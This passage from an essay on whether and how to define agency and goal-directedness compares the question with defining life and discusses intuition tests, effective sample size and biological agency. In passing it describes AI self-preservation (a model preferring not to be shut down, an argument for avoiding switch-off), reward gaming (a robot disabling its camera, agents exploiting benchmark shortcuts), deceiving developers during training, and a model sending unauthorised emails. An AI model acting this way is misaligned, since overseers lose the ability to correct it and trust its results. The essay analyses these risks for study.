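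A commenter also argued that a theory of bounded agents should reduce to the theory of ideal agents as the bounds are removed, following a pattern in science where a new theory contains the old one as a limiting case. Einstein's mechanics, for example, gives Newton's results at low speeds. Wyeth agreed that a clean theory of bounded agents would have to meet this requirement, but pointed out that the requirement doesn't show that such a theory exists.

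They also disagreed about how much existing knowledge matters. Statisticians, economists and game theorists all model agents, and they share powerful tools such as probability theory. Another commenter answered that someone could have said the same of biology before Darwin. Wyeth thinks biologists then lacked even partial answers to some central questions, such as where species come from, and suspects that our understanding of agency is more formal and more unified than biology was in 1800. Wyeth adds that the period in question was short, because Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who had a false but useful explanation of adaptation, was Darwin's contemporary. The dates support the commenter, since Lamarck published his theory in 1809, the year Darwin was born, and *On the Origin of Species* appeared fifty years later.

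The commenter then gave an earlier and a later version of the example. After Carl Linnaeus classified the known organisms in the eighteenth century, a biologist might have thought the confusion was over. A biologist in 1900 knew Darwin's theory but not gene regulatory networks, the systems of genes that switch one another on and off. Either biologist could have failed to imagine how much was left to discover.

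This is a good reason for modesty, but it applies to every science at all times, so it is no indication of whether a better theory of agency is coming. Cleland and Chyba had a stronger case for asking biologists to wait, because nobody has a general theory of life. Agency researchers already have a general theory, and they disagree about whether its flaws matter.

### Many mechanisms under shared limits

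Wyeth prefers to compare agency with life, which few others have done directly. Living things share some principles, such as Darwinian evolution, and some features, such as DNA. Thermodynamics limits what they can do, but within those limits they use a great variety of mechanisms. Wyeth expects the same of agency, with many kinds of agent that tend to solve common problems in similar ways. Researchers could then have several good models of agency but no single theory that covers everything.

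The single-sample problem complicates this comparison, because some items on the list, such as the laws of thermodynamics, would limit life on any planet, while others, such as DNA, may be accidents of one ancestor. Anyone who drew up a similar list for agency would have to ask whether each entry applies to all agents or only to the ones we know. No agent with a finite memory can consider every possible plan. Most agents we know also get tired, but that probably has more to do with having a body than with having goals.

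Wyeth would rather have researchers work on the particular confusions that bear on safety than on a general theory. One is corrigibility, which means that a system reliably lets people correct it. Another is how to build a powerful learning system whose knowledge people can read. Wyeth suggests that what AI safety needs is "more like deconfusion about a specific agent". Studying a specific agent has an advantage similar to the one programmers have when they write a program so that they can prove it correct, even though no method can verify every possible program. The advantage is smaller with language models, because developers train them instead of writing their rules line by line, so the result is closer to a program that someone else handed them.

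This dispute stems from a disagreement about what kind of problem AI safety is. Wyeth calls it an engineering problem, more like landing a person on the moon than discovering relativity. A critic in the comments replied that, by that comparison, AI safety has got about as far as the Tsiolkovsky rocket equation, which relates a rocket's change in speed to the fuel it burns and was published in 1903, 66 years before the moon landing.

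### Five tests drawn from intuition

Researchers who want to define goal-directedness now, before there is a theory of it, need something to check their definition against. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has suggested that intuitions do for philosophy what experimental data do for science. On this view, a definition should mostly agree with our intuitions in simple and obvious cases, and anyone who rejects one of these intuitions needs solid support from most of the others. Alignment researchers therefore went through the literature, much of it on AI safety but some from philosophy and psychology, and turned the intuitions they found into five tests. They did not endorse every intuition but thought any definition had to address all of them.

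The first test of a definition is what it counts as a goal. Any system, even a falling stone, perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to the exact sequence of things it did and 0 to every other sequence. Rohin Shah, in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, wanted "human well-being" to count as a goal but not "pick actions that start with the letter A", and admitted he had no theory of the difference. A definition passes if it restricts which utility functions count, perhaps to simple ones, or if it defines goals in terms of something else, such as the system's own concepts.

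Explainability comes from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by assuming it acts rationally on beliefs and desires. Someone who knows that the Go program AlphaGo is trying to win can predict the result, though not its next move. A definition should provide such explanations, and the more goal-directed a system is, the more they should improve on a purely mechanical account.

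Generalisation means that a goal-directed system adapts when its surroundings change. Psychologists similarly distinguish goals from habits. Habits are quick and take little effort, but they are inflexible, so a driver who sets off for the supermarket may end up at the office.

Unlike the other tests, far-sightedness appears almost entirely in writing on AI safety. By this test, a system is more goal-directed if it pursues goals over longer periods. Neither Dennett nor the psychologists require this. Safety researchers care about it because some of the behaviour they fear, such as deceiving developers during training, benefits the system only later.

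The last test, competence, has two parts. A system needs some minimal ability to reach its goal, or nobody could tell what the goal was, but any ability beyond that minimum should not matter. A bad chess player wants to win as much as a good one does. Efficiency, however, should rise with goal-directedness. One proposed design, the quantilizer, may be a counterexample. It picks at random from the best few per cent of the available actions instead of the very best, to try to avoid the side effects of extreme solutions. It would be less efficient by design but might still reach its goal.

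Intuitions about goals are less like experimental data than the comparison suggests. A measurement can surprise a scientist because it depends on something outside the scientist's head. Intuitions about goals come mostly from dealing with people and animals. As with the experts on life, full agreement among these intuitions would show that people share a concept, but not that the concept fits a language model.

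### A thermostat, a cat and a language-model agent

The five tests are for definitions, but the table turns each one into a question about a system and applies it to a thermostat, a cat waiting at a mouse hole and an agent like the one Arghal and colleagues placed in a grid. The verdicts are informal judgements, not experimental results.

| Question | Thermostat | Cat | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
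| Is there a simple goal, and is it about the world? | Yes, a room at 20 °C | Yes, the mouse | Yes, the goal square, though the experimenters assigned it |
| Does the goal predict more than the mechanism does? | Hardly | Yes | Yes, for now |
| Does it adapt to changes? | To cold weather, but not to a lamp beside its sensor | Yes, to many | Depends on the change |
| How far does it look ahead? | Not at all | Minutes | At most to the end of the run |
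| Is it efficient? | Very | Often not | Varies with the maze |

The efficiency row ranks the thermostat above the cat, and few people would accept that as a ranking of goal-directedness. Dennett includes thermostats among the systems one can treat as having beliefs and desires. But the mechanical description, "it switches the heating on below 20 degrees", is about as short as the goal description, "it wants the room at 20 degrees", and the mechanical one also lets us predict what happens when someone puts a lamp next to the sensor.

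Resemblance to animals affects our judgments of competence most. When a cat misses five mice out of six, nobody concludes that it was indifferent to mice. If an agent wanders around the grid and misses the goal square five times out of six, many observers would conclude that it wasn't after the square. This difference is partly justified, because we know that cats get hungry and that their ancestors lived by hunting. We have no comparable background knowledge about the agent, so the same failures are weaker evidence about its goals.

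Whether a system counts as generalising depends on which changes we consider fair. We would test the cat by moving the mouse or blocking the way. We could also give an artificial agent the same maze drawn with different symbols, and if it then got lost, we might say it had only memorised a pattern. Cats never face that kind of change, so experience with animals gives us little idea of how much such a failure matters.

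If goals must consist of a system's own concepts, its resemblance to us matters again. We readily assume that a cat has some concept of a mouse because its brain and senses are much like ours. The agent can write paragraphs about the goal square, but whether a concept behind those words guides its moves depends on its internal states.

Explainability depends more on our ignorance of how a system works than on resemblance. The cat and the agent both pass because nobody can in practice predict either one by tracing its internal workings. If engineers learned to predict the agent's next move from its internal states, the agent would do worse on this test even though it hadn't changed. The test also works only if someone makes the comparison. In the 1960s, people became emotionally attached to ELIZA, a chatbot that picked out keywords and turned users' sentences into questions, without looking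 for the short mechanical explanation that was available.

Researchers included the test for far-sightedness because of what they fear from AI, not because of examples from animals. The cat scores poorly on it, yet no one doubts that the cat is after the mouse. Even a list of intuitions therefore partly reflects the purpose of whoever compiled it.

### Defining agency for a purpose

Some alignment researchers would start with that purpose, which for them is mainly to judge arguments about risk. One example, which Shah calls the Misspecified Goal argument, is that a very intelligent system will make long-term plans to achieve its goals and will work against us if those goals are even slightly wrong. Researchers who take the "forward" approach formalise our intuitions about goals and then check whether such arguments hold for systems that fit the result. Those who take the "backward" approach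 start from the arguments and look for the property a system must have for them to work. One supporter of the backward approach noted that if no such property exists, the arguments are wrong, which would be worth knowing.

A researcher who tried the backward approach soon gave it up. The test case was Stephen Omohundro's argument that AI systems with almost any goal will try to improve themselves and become more rational, because both would help them reach that goal. The argument works only if a system tends to do whatever makes it better at achieving its goals. But that is roughly what people already mean by "goal-directed", so the backward approach led back to the intuitions it was supposed to replace.

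In reply, another researcher asked which intuitions the forward approach would use. If they are only about humans, the approach will probably miss important ideas, and if they are about superintelligent machines, it hardly differs from the backward approach. The researcher also saw no reason to expect a formal definition of agency when philosophers have never found one for tables or democracy. They thought it would be better to treat agency as a loose cluster of traits, ask which traits should be included and how they affect one another, and then break each trait down in the same way.

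The critic proposes a practical plan, based on the idea that dangerous agents would probably share certain ways of thinking, such as making long-term plans. Researchers would look for the traits that add a lot of danger but little capability, then design training that keeps those traits from arising. The first researcher conceded that the distinction between the two approaches was shaky, but still thought there was a core concept, close to human goal-directedness, that people could adapt for AI.

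Defining agency for a particular purpose lets us decide how much each resemblance should count, which Abbott and Persson's scoring of organisms left open. For safety, long-term planning counts a great deal and getting tired does not count at all. But a definition chosen to make the risk arguments work is no evidence that the risk is real. Someone still has to find out whether actual systems have the traits in the definition.

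### Agency as a judgement that people make

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) reject the other answers' shared assumption that agency belongs to the agent. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and now to machines, in particular social settings. They therefore consider it nonsense to say that AI systems have "increasing agency". They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured".

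Timaite and Castelle draw part of their evidence from grammar. In some languages, such as Samoan, speakers can mark "the boy" in "the boy threw the rock" differently from "the boy" in "the boy fell". Anthropologists can use these markers to study whom speakers treat as an agent, and when. Timaite and Castelle also cite a study in which some people who talked to a chatbot saw it as an agent and others did not. They propose that researchers ask when people start treating an AI system as an agent that can answer for its actions, which sociologists call "social licensing". This matters for policy because a company that persuades the public that its model is an agent may also shift the blame for harm onto the model.

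The argument about blame is persuasive, but disagreement among observers is a weak reason to deny that agency is a property. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but whether viruses have a metabolism is still a matter of fact. People can also disagree about something because they are bad at judging it. An account of attribution helps with the social question of who should answer for Claude Opus 4.6's unauthorised emails, but whether the model will send another when nobody is watching does not depend on how anyone describes it.

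*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reaches a similar view from within AI research. It examines the technical and conceptual problems of formalising goals, concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and proposes modelling it as a property that emerges among interacting agents. Even if a score depends on the observer, it may still be useful. A train passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from the next seat, but we can calculate it exactly once we specify which. Researchers who measure goal-directedness might similarly have to state which goals and rival explanations the observer considered.

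### Classifying systems already in use

The best reason not to wait is that people have to classify AI systems now. A developer must decide which products need a human to approve their actions, and a regulator writing a rule about agents has to say which systems it covers. Waiting for a theory would leave both without an answer, possibly for decades.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) shows that the companies that make these systems don't agree on the word either. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's description requires a language model to decide, as it goes along, how to do the task and which tools to use. A program might take each invoice from an inbox, use a language model to extract the amount, and then file the result, always in that order. It seems to meet OpenAI's description, since it does the job by itself,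 but it doesn't meet Anthropic's, because the programmer fixed the steps in advance. OpenAI's description, read literally, might even cover a thermostat.

Unclear terms also affect users. Lassiter and Bent report a study by Shome and colleagues in which some people were wrong about when they had to take over from an agent. Some also hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go, a problem Shome and colleagues call "prompt gambling".

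Lassiter and Bent do not try to settle what an agent is. They build on Bent's earlier notion of "agenticness", the degree to which a system shows characteristics people commonly associate with agents, and they survey ways of measuring it along five dimensions:

- environmental interaction, or how well the system perceives and affects its surroundings;
- learning and adaptation;
- autonomy, or how well it operates without outside guidance;
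- goal-directed behaviour, or how well it forms, understands and achieves objectives;
- temporal coherence, or how consistent its memory, context and intentions stay over time.

They publish the collected measures as an online "Agent Compendium". One of these measures, for navigation, would suit the grid:

SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *Sᵢ* × *ℓᵢ* / max(*pᵢ*, *ℓᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of runs, *Sᵢ* is 1 if the agent reached the goal in run *i* and 0 otherwise, *ℓᵢ* is the length of the shortest route, and *pᵢ* is the length of the route the agent took. Suppose the shortest route is 10 steps in each of three runs. An agent that takes 10 steps in the first, takes 15 in the second and never arrives in the third scores 1, 0.67 and 0, for an average of 0.56.

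Two laboratories that use this formula on the same mazes can compare their results without agreeing on what agency is, which is the purpose of a working criterion. But the experimenter supplies the goal, so the formula measures how well a system carries out an assigned task, not whether the goal is the system's own. Lassiter and Bent note that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their benchmark scores and that current evaluations seldom catch them. A high score may therefore come from a system that is doing something other than the task.

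A set of measures also cannot determine how much autonomy should trigger a rule. People have to decide that, much as the doctors decided to treat whole-brain death as death. Timaite and Castelle are right that such decisions are social. A better theory of agency would inform these decisions, but people would still have to make them.

### How far the argument from water carries over

When Cleland and Chyba argued against defining life early, they assumed that life is a natural kind, like water. The case for agency being one is weaker. Wyeth expects agency to have a variety of mechanisms, the critic of the forward approach compares it to tables and democracy, and Timaite and Castelle deny that it is a property at all. If any of them is right, agency has no hidden nature for a theory to discover, and people can choose a definition as soon as they agree on what the definition is for.

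But nobody knows this yet, and it may take a theory to find out. Like "jade", the word "agent" might cover several different things, such as systems that search through possible plans and systems that follow well-learned habits, each with its own nature. In that case the argument from water would fail for agency as a whole but apply to each kind.

Part of the argument holds even if agency has no underlying nature. A liquid can pass for water without being water, and a system can pass every behavioural test in the laboratory without being safe. Whether it will behave the same way in an untested situation depends on how it works, however people choose to define agency.

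Until there is a theory of agency, developers who record only whether a system is an agent will have little to go back to when someone finds that the word covered two different properties. Separate results for planning, adaptation and autonomy would let them reclassify old systems without testing them all again.

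## Counting the independent examples

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented the Royal Anthropological Institute with a comparison of marriage customs in 350 cultures. He read the patterns as evidence that societies everywhere pass through the same stages. Francis Galton, who was in the audience, objected that some of these cultures might share an ancestor and others might have borrowed customs from their neighbours. Galton held that customs from a common source are duplicate copies of one original, a point *Parasites and politics* restates for modern researchers. Tylor therefore did not know how many of the 350 cultures were independent cases.

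The same objection applies to anyone who generalises about agents from people, animals and machines. A researcher can address it by listing the examples, tracing what each inherited or copied from the others, and counting independent origins instead of individuals.

The number of independent examples depends on the feature being considered. Bats and birds inherited four limbs from a common ancestor but evolved wings separately, so they are one independent example of having four limbs and two of flight. Likewise, we can count independent examples of goal-directed systems only after naming the feature that may or may not be essential to goal-directedness.

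For a feature that is either present or absent, Bartoszek (2015), in *Phylogenetic effective sample size*, repeats other biologists' point that the number of independent cases cannot exceed the number of separate evolutionary changes, however many species have the feature. Researchers usually don't know how many changes there were. If they use the number of species instead, their results look more certain than they are.

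### What a thousand related species are worth

The figures in this example are invented, because nobody has measured how strongly the known agents resemble one another through shared origins. Suppose biologists want to estimate how far ahead agents typically plan, so they measure this in *n* species. Let *r* be the correlation between any two species' values. It is 0 if knowing one species' value doesn't help you guess the other's, and 1 if the two always match.

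If each measurement has variance σ², the average of *n* independent measurements has variance σ²/*n*. Correlation raises this to σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, because related species tend to err in the same direction and their errors don't cancel. The effective sample size is the number of independent species that would give an equally precise average:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 1,000 species and a correlation of 0.9, this comes to 1,000/900.1, or about 1.1 independent examples. Ten species or a million would also count as about 1.1. The correlation matters far more than the number of species. At 0.5 the thousand species count as about 2, at 0.1 as about 10, and at 0.01 as about 91.

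The formula assumes that every pair of species is equally correlated. If the correlations differ, using their average still gives the right number for an unweighted mean, but researchers can get a more precise estimate by giving more weight to species with few close relatives. Bartoszek gives the general version, which uses a separate correlation for each pair.

Ané (2008), in *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, calculated the number of independent examples in real family trees, assuming that traits drift at random over time. For estimating a trait of the common ancestor, 49 mammal species counted as 6.11 independent ones, and 25 plant species as 5.54. Ané also proved that adding species cannot raise this number above *kT*/*t*, where *k* is the number of branches leaving the common ancestor, *t* is the length of the shortest of them, and *T* is the time from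 the ancestor to the present. If two branches left the ancestor and each lasted half the total time before dividing again, the limit is 4. Choosing species from early-splitting branches helps more than adding species. On both trees, 15 species chosen this way gave nearly the maximum.

These numbers measure how precisely a sample estimates an average. Bartoszek points out that a sample may contain more independent information than these numbers capture, and proposes other measures for it. A thousand species that count as 1.1 independent examples for estimating an average can therefore still be worth studying for other purposes.

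For a feature that is present or absent, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate. If *s* of *n* independent cases had the feature, the probability that the next one has it is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One case out of one gives 2/3, and ten out of ten gives 11/12. Someone who counted a thousand related species as a thousand cases would get 1,001/1,002, but those species might amount to only one independent case, which gives 2/3.

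The rule assumes that the cases are independent, that every possible frequency of the feature was equally likely at the start, and that we know nothing else relevant. The starting assumption about frequencies has a large effect when there are few cases. A sceptic who began as if they had already seen one case with the feature and nine without it would put the probability at 2/11, or 18 per cent, after seeing one real case with the feature, and at 55 per cent after seeing ten.

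The way people choose the cases matters too. If they call something an agent only when it has the feature, every agent on their list will have it, so the count is not evidence that agency and the feature go together.

Laplace's rule is also about only the next case, while a claim that some feature is essential to agents is about all of them. On Laplace's assumptions, the probability that the next ten cases all have the feature is only 1/6 after seeing it in one case, and 11/21 after seeing it in ten. Counting alone cannot bring anyone close to certainty about every possible agent. Laplace used the rule to calculate the chance that the Sun would rise tomorrow, but added that the chance was far greater for someone who understood why it rises.

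### Whether other organisms are agents at all

We have to decide which systems count as goal-directed before we can count their origins, and biologists disagree even about organisms. The science writer Philip Ball describes the dispute in *Is Life Just Different?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Most biologists accept that a hare running from a fox looks goal-directed, but they disagree about whether it helps to say that the hare has agency.

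Supporters think explanations based on genes leave too much out. A hare's genes may make it cautious, but whether it darts left or right depends on what it sees and what it has learned. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell understands agency as the capacity to act in the world for reasons of one's own, and he thinks all organisms can be genuine causes of what they do. The biologist Sonia Sultan and two colleagues define it as a living system's capacity to contribute to its own persistence by regulating itself in response to conditions. Sultan stresses that agency in this sense requires no conscious desire, and she regards its existence as a testable hypothesis.

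James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne replied in *Biological agency* that the idea is "a concept without a research program". They argue that it either renames something biologists already study, such as flexible behaviour, or adds a mysterious power that explains nothing. If agency is the capacity to act in ways that serve a goal, they argue, then explaining such an act by the organism's agency is circular. DiFrisco told Ball that the word "agency" gets its meaning from the way people talk about one another's intentions and beliefs. In his view, natural selection explains why a hare runs from foxes, and nobody can test the further claim that the hare devised the goal itself, because it cannot report its mental states.

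Ball has taken a side in this dispute, writing in *A response to ‘Biological agency’* that DiFrisco and Gawne had "tilted at a broad target". In the Quanta essay he argues that the hare is really trying to escape, and that biologists already give organisms' choices a role in evolution. When animals start eating a new plant, for example, they change which traits natural selection favours in their descendants. But he accepts that no proper theory of agency exists yet. Such a theory would have to explain how organisms arrive at their goals and whether anyone can measure how much agency they have.

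DiFrisco and Gawne's objection works against anyone who offers "agency" as the whole explanation. It is weaker against a supporter who goes on to ask how a hare weighs hunger against danger, but then the explanation comes from those details, and a biologist could give the same explanation without using the word "agency".

The dispute greatly affects how many examples we have, but hardly affects how many separate origins they have. The list may shrink to humans if DiFrisco is right, while it includes every organism if Sultan is right. Either way, everything on the list descends from one ancestor.

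*Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) offers a rough test of which biological things could have goals. A thing is a candidate if it could be isolated, put back at random somewhere in its normal environment, and still keep itself going and, where that applies, reproduce. Free-living cells pass, as do most animals, plants and fungi, and honeybee colonies, which beekeepers routinely move. Most genes and organs fail, because they work only if put back in exactly the right place.

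Whether a candidate passes the test depends on its environment. Retrotransposons are stretches of DNA that copy themselves from one part of the genome to another. Some carry instructions for the proteins they need and pass the test inside a cell, while others pass only if their neighbours supply those proteins. Bourrat and Barron don't claim that every candidate really has goals. They leave open, for instance, whether a bacterium that swims towards food has any representation of its surroundings.

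Bourrat and Barron limit their test to biology. A language model would presumably fail it, since a copy of the model's file left on a random computer does nothing until someone runs it. It could fail because it has no goals, or because they built the test around what organisms do.

### What each example inherited

Octopuses are the best-known animal case. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than half a billion years ago and was probably a small, worm-like creature. Both lines have since evolved large brains and flexible problem-solving, an example of convergent evolution. Behaviour that two lines evolved separately is less likely to be an accident of one of them. A resemblance between chimpanzees and gorillas is weaker evidence, because they probably inherited much of what they share from a common ancestor.

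But octopuses and vertebrates both inherited from their common ancestor nerve cells and a body to keep alive, and natural selection shaped both. They therefore count as two cases when we ask about complex brains, but as one when we ask whether an agent needs a body.

Plants and bacteria split from our line much earlier and have no nervous system. If they have goals, then goals don't require nerve cells. One clear counterexample can show this without a count of independent origins, but only if people agree that it has goals, which DiFrisco disputes. Plants and bacteria aren't independent examples for testing whether goals require life, because they are alive and share our ancestry.

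Firms and states are made up of people, and Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, allow that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent. A company can pursue a plan for longer than any employee works there, so it may help us find out whether an agent needs one brain or one body. But its goals and its ability to plan come from human minds, and companies imitate one another, so they are not fully independent examples. *Parasites and politics* and *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* describe the same problem for societies and countries, which means that two hundred states provide far fewer than two hundred independent examples.

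Game-playing programs are more likely to be independent examples. Engineers train many of them by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Chai and Railton report that its play improved as its developers removed human input, and that it found entirely new moves. If AlphaZero and human grandmasters protect the king in the same way, neither learned it from the other, so the similarity probably comes from the game. But the developers chose the game, the reward and the learning method, so AlphaZero did not arrive at the goal of winning independently.

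Language models are physically less like us than an octopus is. Chai and Railton note that the models' training starts from scratch and differs fundamentally from the way people learn language. Yet the text they learn from is full of people wanting things, making plans and explaining themselves, and much of what a model writes about goals may come from that text. Different language models also provide few independent examples, since developers use similar designs and much of the same text.

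### Copying and building in

As examples of goal-directedness, language models depend on humans because they learned from us. Suppose a model writes that it would rather not be shut down. It may have written this because any system with goals tends to avoid being stopped, or because it has read thousands of stories in which people and fictional robots beg to go on living. If the second explanation is right, the sentence reflects a trait copied from humans and isn't evidence about agents in general. The trait might still matter for safety, because a model that acts out a copied fear could do harm.

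Copying causes particular trouble for DiFrisco's suggestion that we can test claims about a creature's own goals if it can report its mental states. Language models produce such reports fluently, but they learned to do so from people who had mental states to report. DiFrisco was discussing organisms, where this problem rarely arises because an animal such as a hare does not learn from people's written accounts of their mental states.

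Reinforcement learners can also depend on our theories of agency. Some researchers hold that all agents maximise some reward, and designers often build programs to maximise reward because they have this theory in mind. Such a program's success shows that a reward maximiser is possible and can be useful, but it is no evidence that an agent nobody designed would maximise reward.

Behaviour that designers neither built in nor expected is more informative. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) repeats an example of a cleaning robot that receives a reward when its sensors register no mess, and so turns off its camera. The robot found this trick itself, although its designers supplied the reward. If systems with unrelated designs and no human text to learn from kept disabling their sensors, that would be fairly independent evidence about reward maximisers, but it would not show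 that every agent is a reward maximiser.

With these origins traced, the count differs from one feature to the next:

| Feature | Known independent origins | What limits the count |
|---|---|---|
| Life | One | All known organisms share an ancestor |
| Complex brains and flexible behaviour | At least two | Octopuses and vertebrates share nerve cells |
| Strong play at chess or Go | Two | Humans chose AlphaZero's goal and training method |
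| Talking about one's own goals | One | Language models learned from human text |
| Maximising reward | None among systems designed to do it | Designers built the feature in |

Counted strictly, we have one independent example of agency as a whole, because people are a product of life on Earth and people made every artificial system on the list. That may be too strict, because shared ancestry matters only if it explains the feature in question, and it doesn't explain AlphaZero's new moves. We can fairly count one full example of agents that came to have goals without a designer, and several partial examples that can each settle a narrower question.

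### Claims that one biosphere can support

The philosopher Carlos Mariscal used digital heredity to show that a good explanation can support a general claim without more examples. In the same chapter of Dick's collection, he gives similar explanations from geometry and physics. When a round cell doubles in width, its surface grows fourfold and its volume eightfold, so it has less surface to take in food for each unit of volume. This limits the size of an unassisted cell on any planet. His example from physics is that large predators are rare compared with plants because of how energy passes along a food chain. Anyone who thinks this pattern is peculiar to Earth would have to explain each instance by some local accident.

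Living things everywhere also face shared problems, such as resisting radiation and passing on their traits accurately. If a problem has few solutions, Mariscal expects the same ones to recur. Repeated episodes within one biosphere can then be useful evidence. Diversity has increased after each of several mass extinctions on Earth, and if biologists can explain what causes this pattern, they might reasonably expect it elsewhere.

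Carol Cleland, who argued against defining life too early, gives the counterexample of a scientist who has to work out the essential features of mammals from zebras alone. The scientist might conclude that all mammals have hooves and stripes, and ignore mammary glands because only half of zebras have them. Mariscal replies that the example is unfair, because only a shared history makes mammals a group. From zebras, a scientist could still learn that vision is an adaptation, and could expect similar creatures under similar pressures to evolve something like it. This reply is reasonable, but it only helps us predict what to expect under given conditions. People also wanted to know what a thing needs in order to count as alive, and the reply leaves that open.

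Mariscal's rule is that a claim applies only as widely as the least general fact that supports it. The rule can be hard to apply, as the genetic code shows. Mariscal uses the code as an example of a historical accident, but notes research suggesting that 99.97 per cent of possible codes would cope less well with errors. Natural selection may therefore explain part of what looked like chance. Thousands of other codes would work equally well, so we still need history to explain why life on Earth has this one.

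Mariscal writes only about life, but we can sort claims about agents in the same way. Animals avoid death largely because ancestors who didn't avoid it left fewer descendants. That reason doesn't apply to a system with no such ancestors, but a different one might. A system that has to keep running to reach its goal, and that takes this into account when it plans, has a reason to avoid being switched off. This argument doesn't rely on facts about animals, so it needs no second example of an agent. It applies only if the system has a goal and plans for it, and we can't tell from the argument whether any particular language model does either.

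### Testing a theory on the only example

Pierce (2022), in *Life is the self-regulating conversion of thermodynamic disequilibria into directed motion*, denies that having only one biosphere to study is a serious obstacle to a theory. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace proposed natural selection after studying life on one planet, and biologists have since tested it with fossils and genes. Pierce thinks that finding organisms on a thousand planets would change our confidence in the theory but not the theory itself.

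Pierce's own theory defines life as a self-regulating process that turns the random motion of molecules into directed motion. Heat makes all molecules jostle at random, but the shape of some biological molecules lets them move only in certain directions, like a ratchet. The motor protein myosin V, for example, "walks" along a filament and produces a force. Researchers can test parts of this theory on Earth by checking whether the molecules that keep cells alive work this way.

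Scientists can propose and test a theory with one biosphere, as Pierce says, but tests on Earth mostly show whether the theory is true of life on Earth. Pierce accepts that organisms on Mars might evolve by some other principle, and if they did, biologists would have to stop treating natural selection as a theory of all life. The single-sample problem is about how confident we can be that a theory applies to all life, which Pierce sets aside.

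The argument supports studying agency with the examples we have. Researchers can develop a theory of goals by studying rats or people, use it to predict what happens when they change the surroundings or damage part of the brain, and then try it on an artificial system. A failure on the artificial system would be useful because it would show that part of the theory applies only to animals.

### If only living things can be agents

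Kiefer would exclude artificial systems from the list of examples. He thinks agency is the capacity to originate change and occurs roughly wherever there is life, so current AI systems, which are not alive, only simulate agents. If he is right, our sample is missing only living things we haven't encountered.

Kiefer distinguishes knowledge from desire. Almost any physical trace can store information, so machines can easily have something like knowledge, but a desire has to produce action from within. In a living thing, Kiefer argues, small random fluctuations in the material combine into the behaviour of the whole. A digital computer filters out such fluctuations as noise because they would make its program break down. Kiefer concludes that the software has no motivation of its own, because its behaviour does not arise from the physical activity beneath it.

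He connects this with mathematical accounts of what makes systems explore. One of them, empowerment, measures how much difference a system's actions make to what happens next:

*I*(*S*; *A*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*A*)

Here *A* is the action, *S* is the state that follows, and *H* is uncertainty, measured in bits. Suppose an agent in an open grid cell chooses each of four directions equally often. Before we know its choice, there are four equally likely next cells, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Once we know the choice, no uncertainty remains, so the empowerment is 2 bits. If walls block all four directions, every choice leaves the agent in place and the empowerment is 0. An agent that seeks empowerment will therefore prefer open spaces.

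The formula doesn't require life, and a programmer could give this objective to software. Kiefer accepts that, but holds that the hardware must physically carry out the process, not just calculate it. However, the main evidence for this requirement comes from living things on Earth. They all work with noisy chemistry, so we cannot tell from them whether noise is essential to desire or just a feature of the materials available to evolution. Kiefer adds that a lack of real motivation would explain why AI systems exploit flaws in their rewards. But people also exploit flaws in their targets, as when a teacher drills pupils on last year's exam to earn a bonus, so this behaviour doesn't clearly separate living agents from simulated ones.

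Kiefer's definition of life is also broad enough to include fire as a minimal case. Lightning starts fires that don't come from earlier fires, so on this definition minimal agency has begun independently countless times. These examples are little help in understanding planning or deception because, as Kiefer says, a bigger fire is not more complex in an interesting way.

The view also leaves room for artificial agents in the future. Kiefer points to experimental hardware that uses its own random fluctuations to compute. If engineers built an agent from such hardware and it turned out to have desires, it would be a new example by Kiefer's standard, but the engineers would have copied the crucial feature from living things.

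## Scoring behaviour against a candidate goal

Researchers can study the systems they have even when few independent agents are available. An observer who suspects that a system has a particular goal can assume that it does, predict what it will do, and check how often the predictions are correct. The observer doesn't need a theory of agency or a position on whether goals require a living body. Several research groups have turned this procedure into a numerical score, but researchers disagree about what such scores measure.

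### The intentional stance in use

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as its designer intended. We can tell when an alarm clock will ring from the time it is set for, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, it may no longer work as designed, and we have to use the physical stance to predict what it will do.

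The third strategy is the intentional stance, from which alignment researchers drew their explainability test. The observer works out what the thing ought to believe, given where it is and what it has encountered, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. A typical chess position has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable. Someone who assumes that the opponent wants to win can therefore rule out most moves without being able to name the right one.

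In an example from Dennett, a woman answers the telephone, sounds pleased that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss, and asks for a bottle of wine. A listener can predict from this that a car will pull up and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A physicist who tracked every particle could predict the same thing, but only by calculating every junction and near miss on the drive.

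Dennett holds that any system this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs and desires. But the strategy works a little on almost anything. An electrician once explained to him, for example, that lightning "always wants to find the best way to ground". A test based on the strategy therefore needs a way to exclude cases where the strategy works too easily.

### Why every system maximises some utility function

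One might propose that a system is goal-directed if its behaviour maximises some utility function, but, as the falling stone showed, every system passes that test. The function only has to match a record of what the system does in each situation, where a situation includes everything that has happened so far:

*u*(history) = 1 if every action in the history matches the record, and 0 otherwise.

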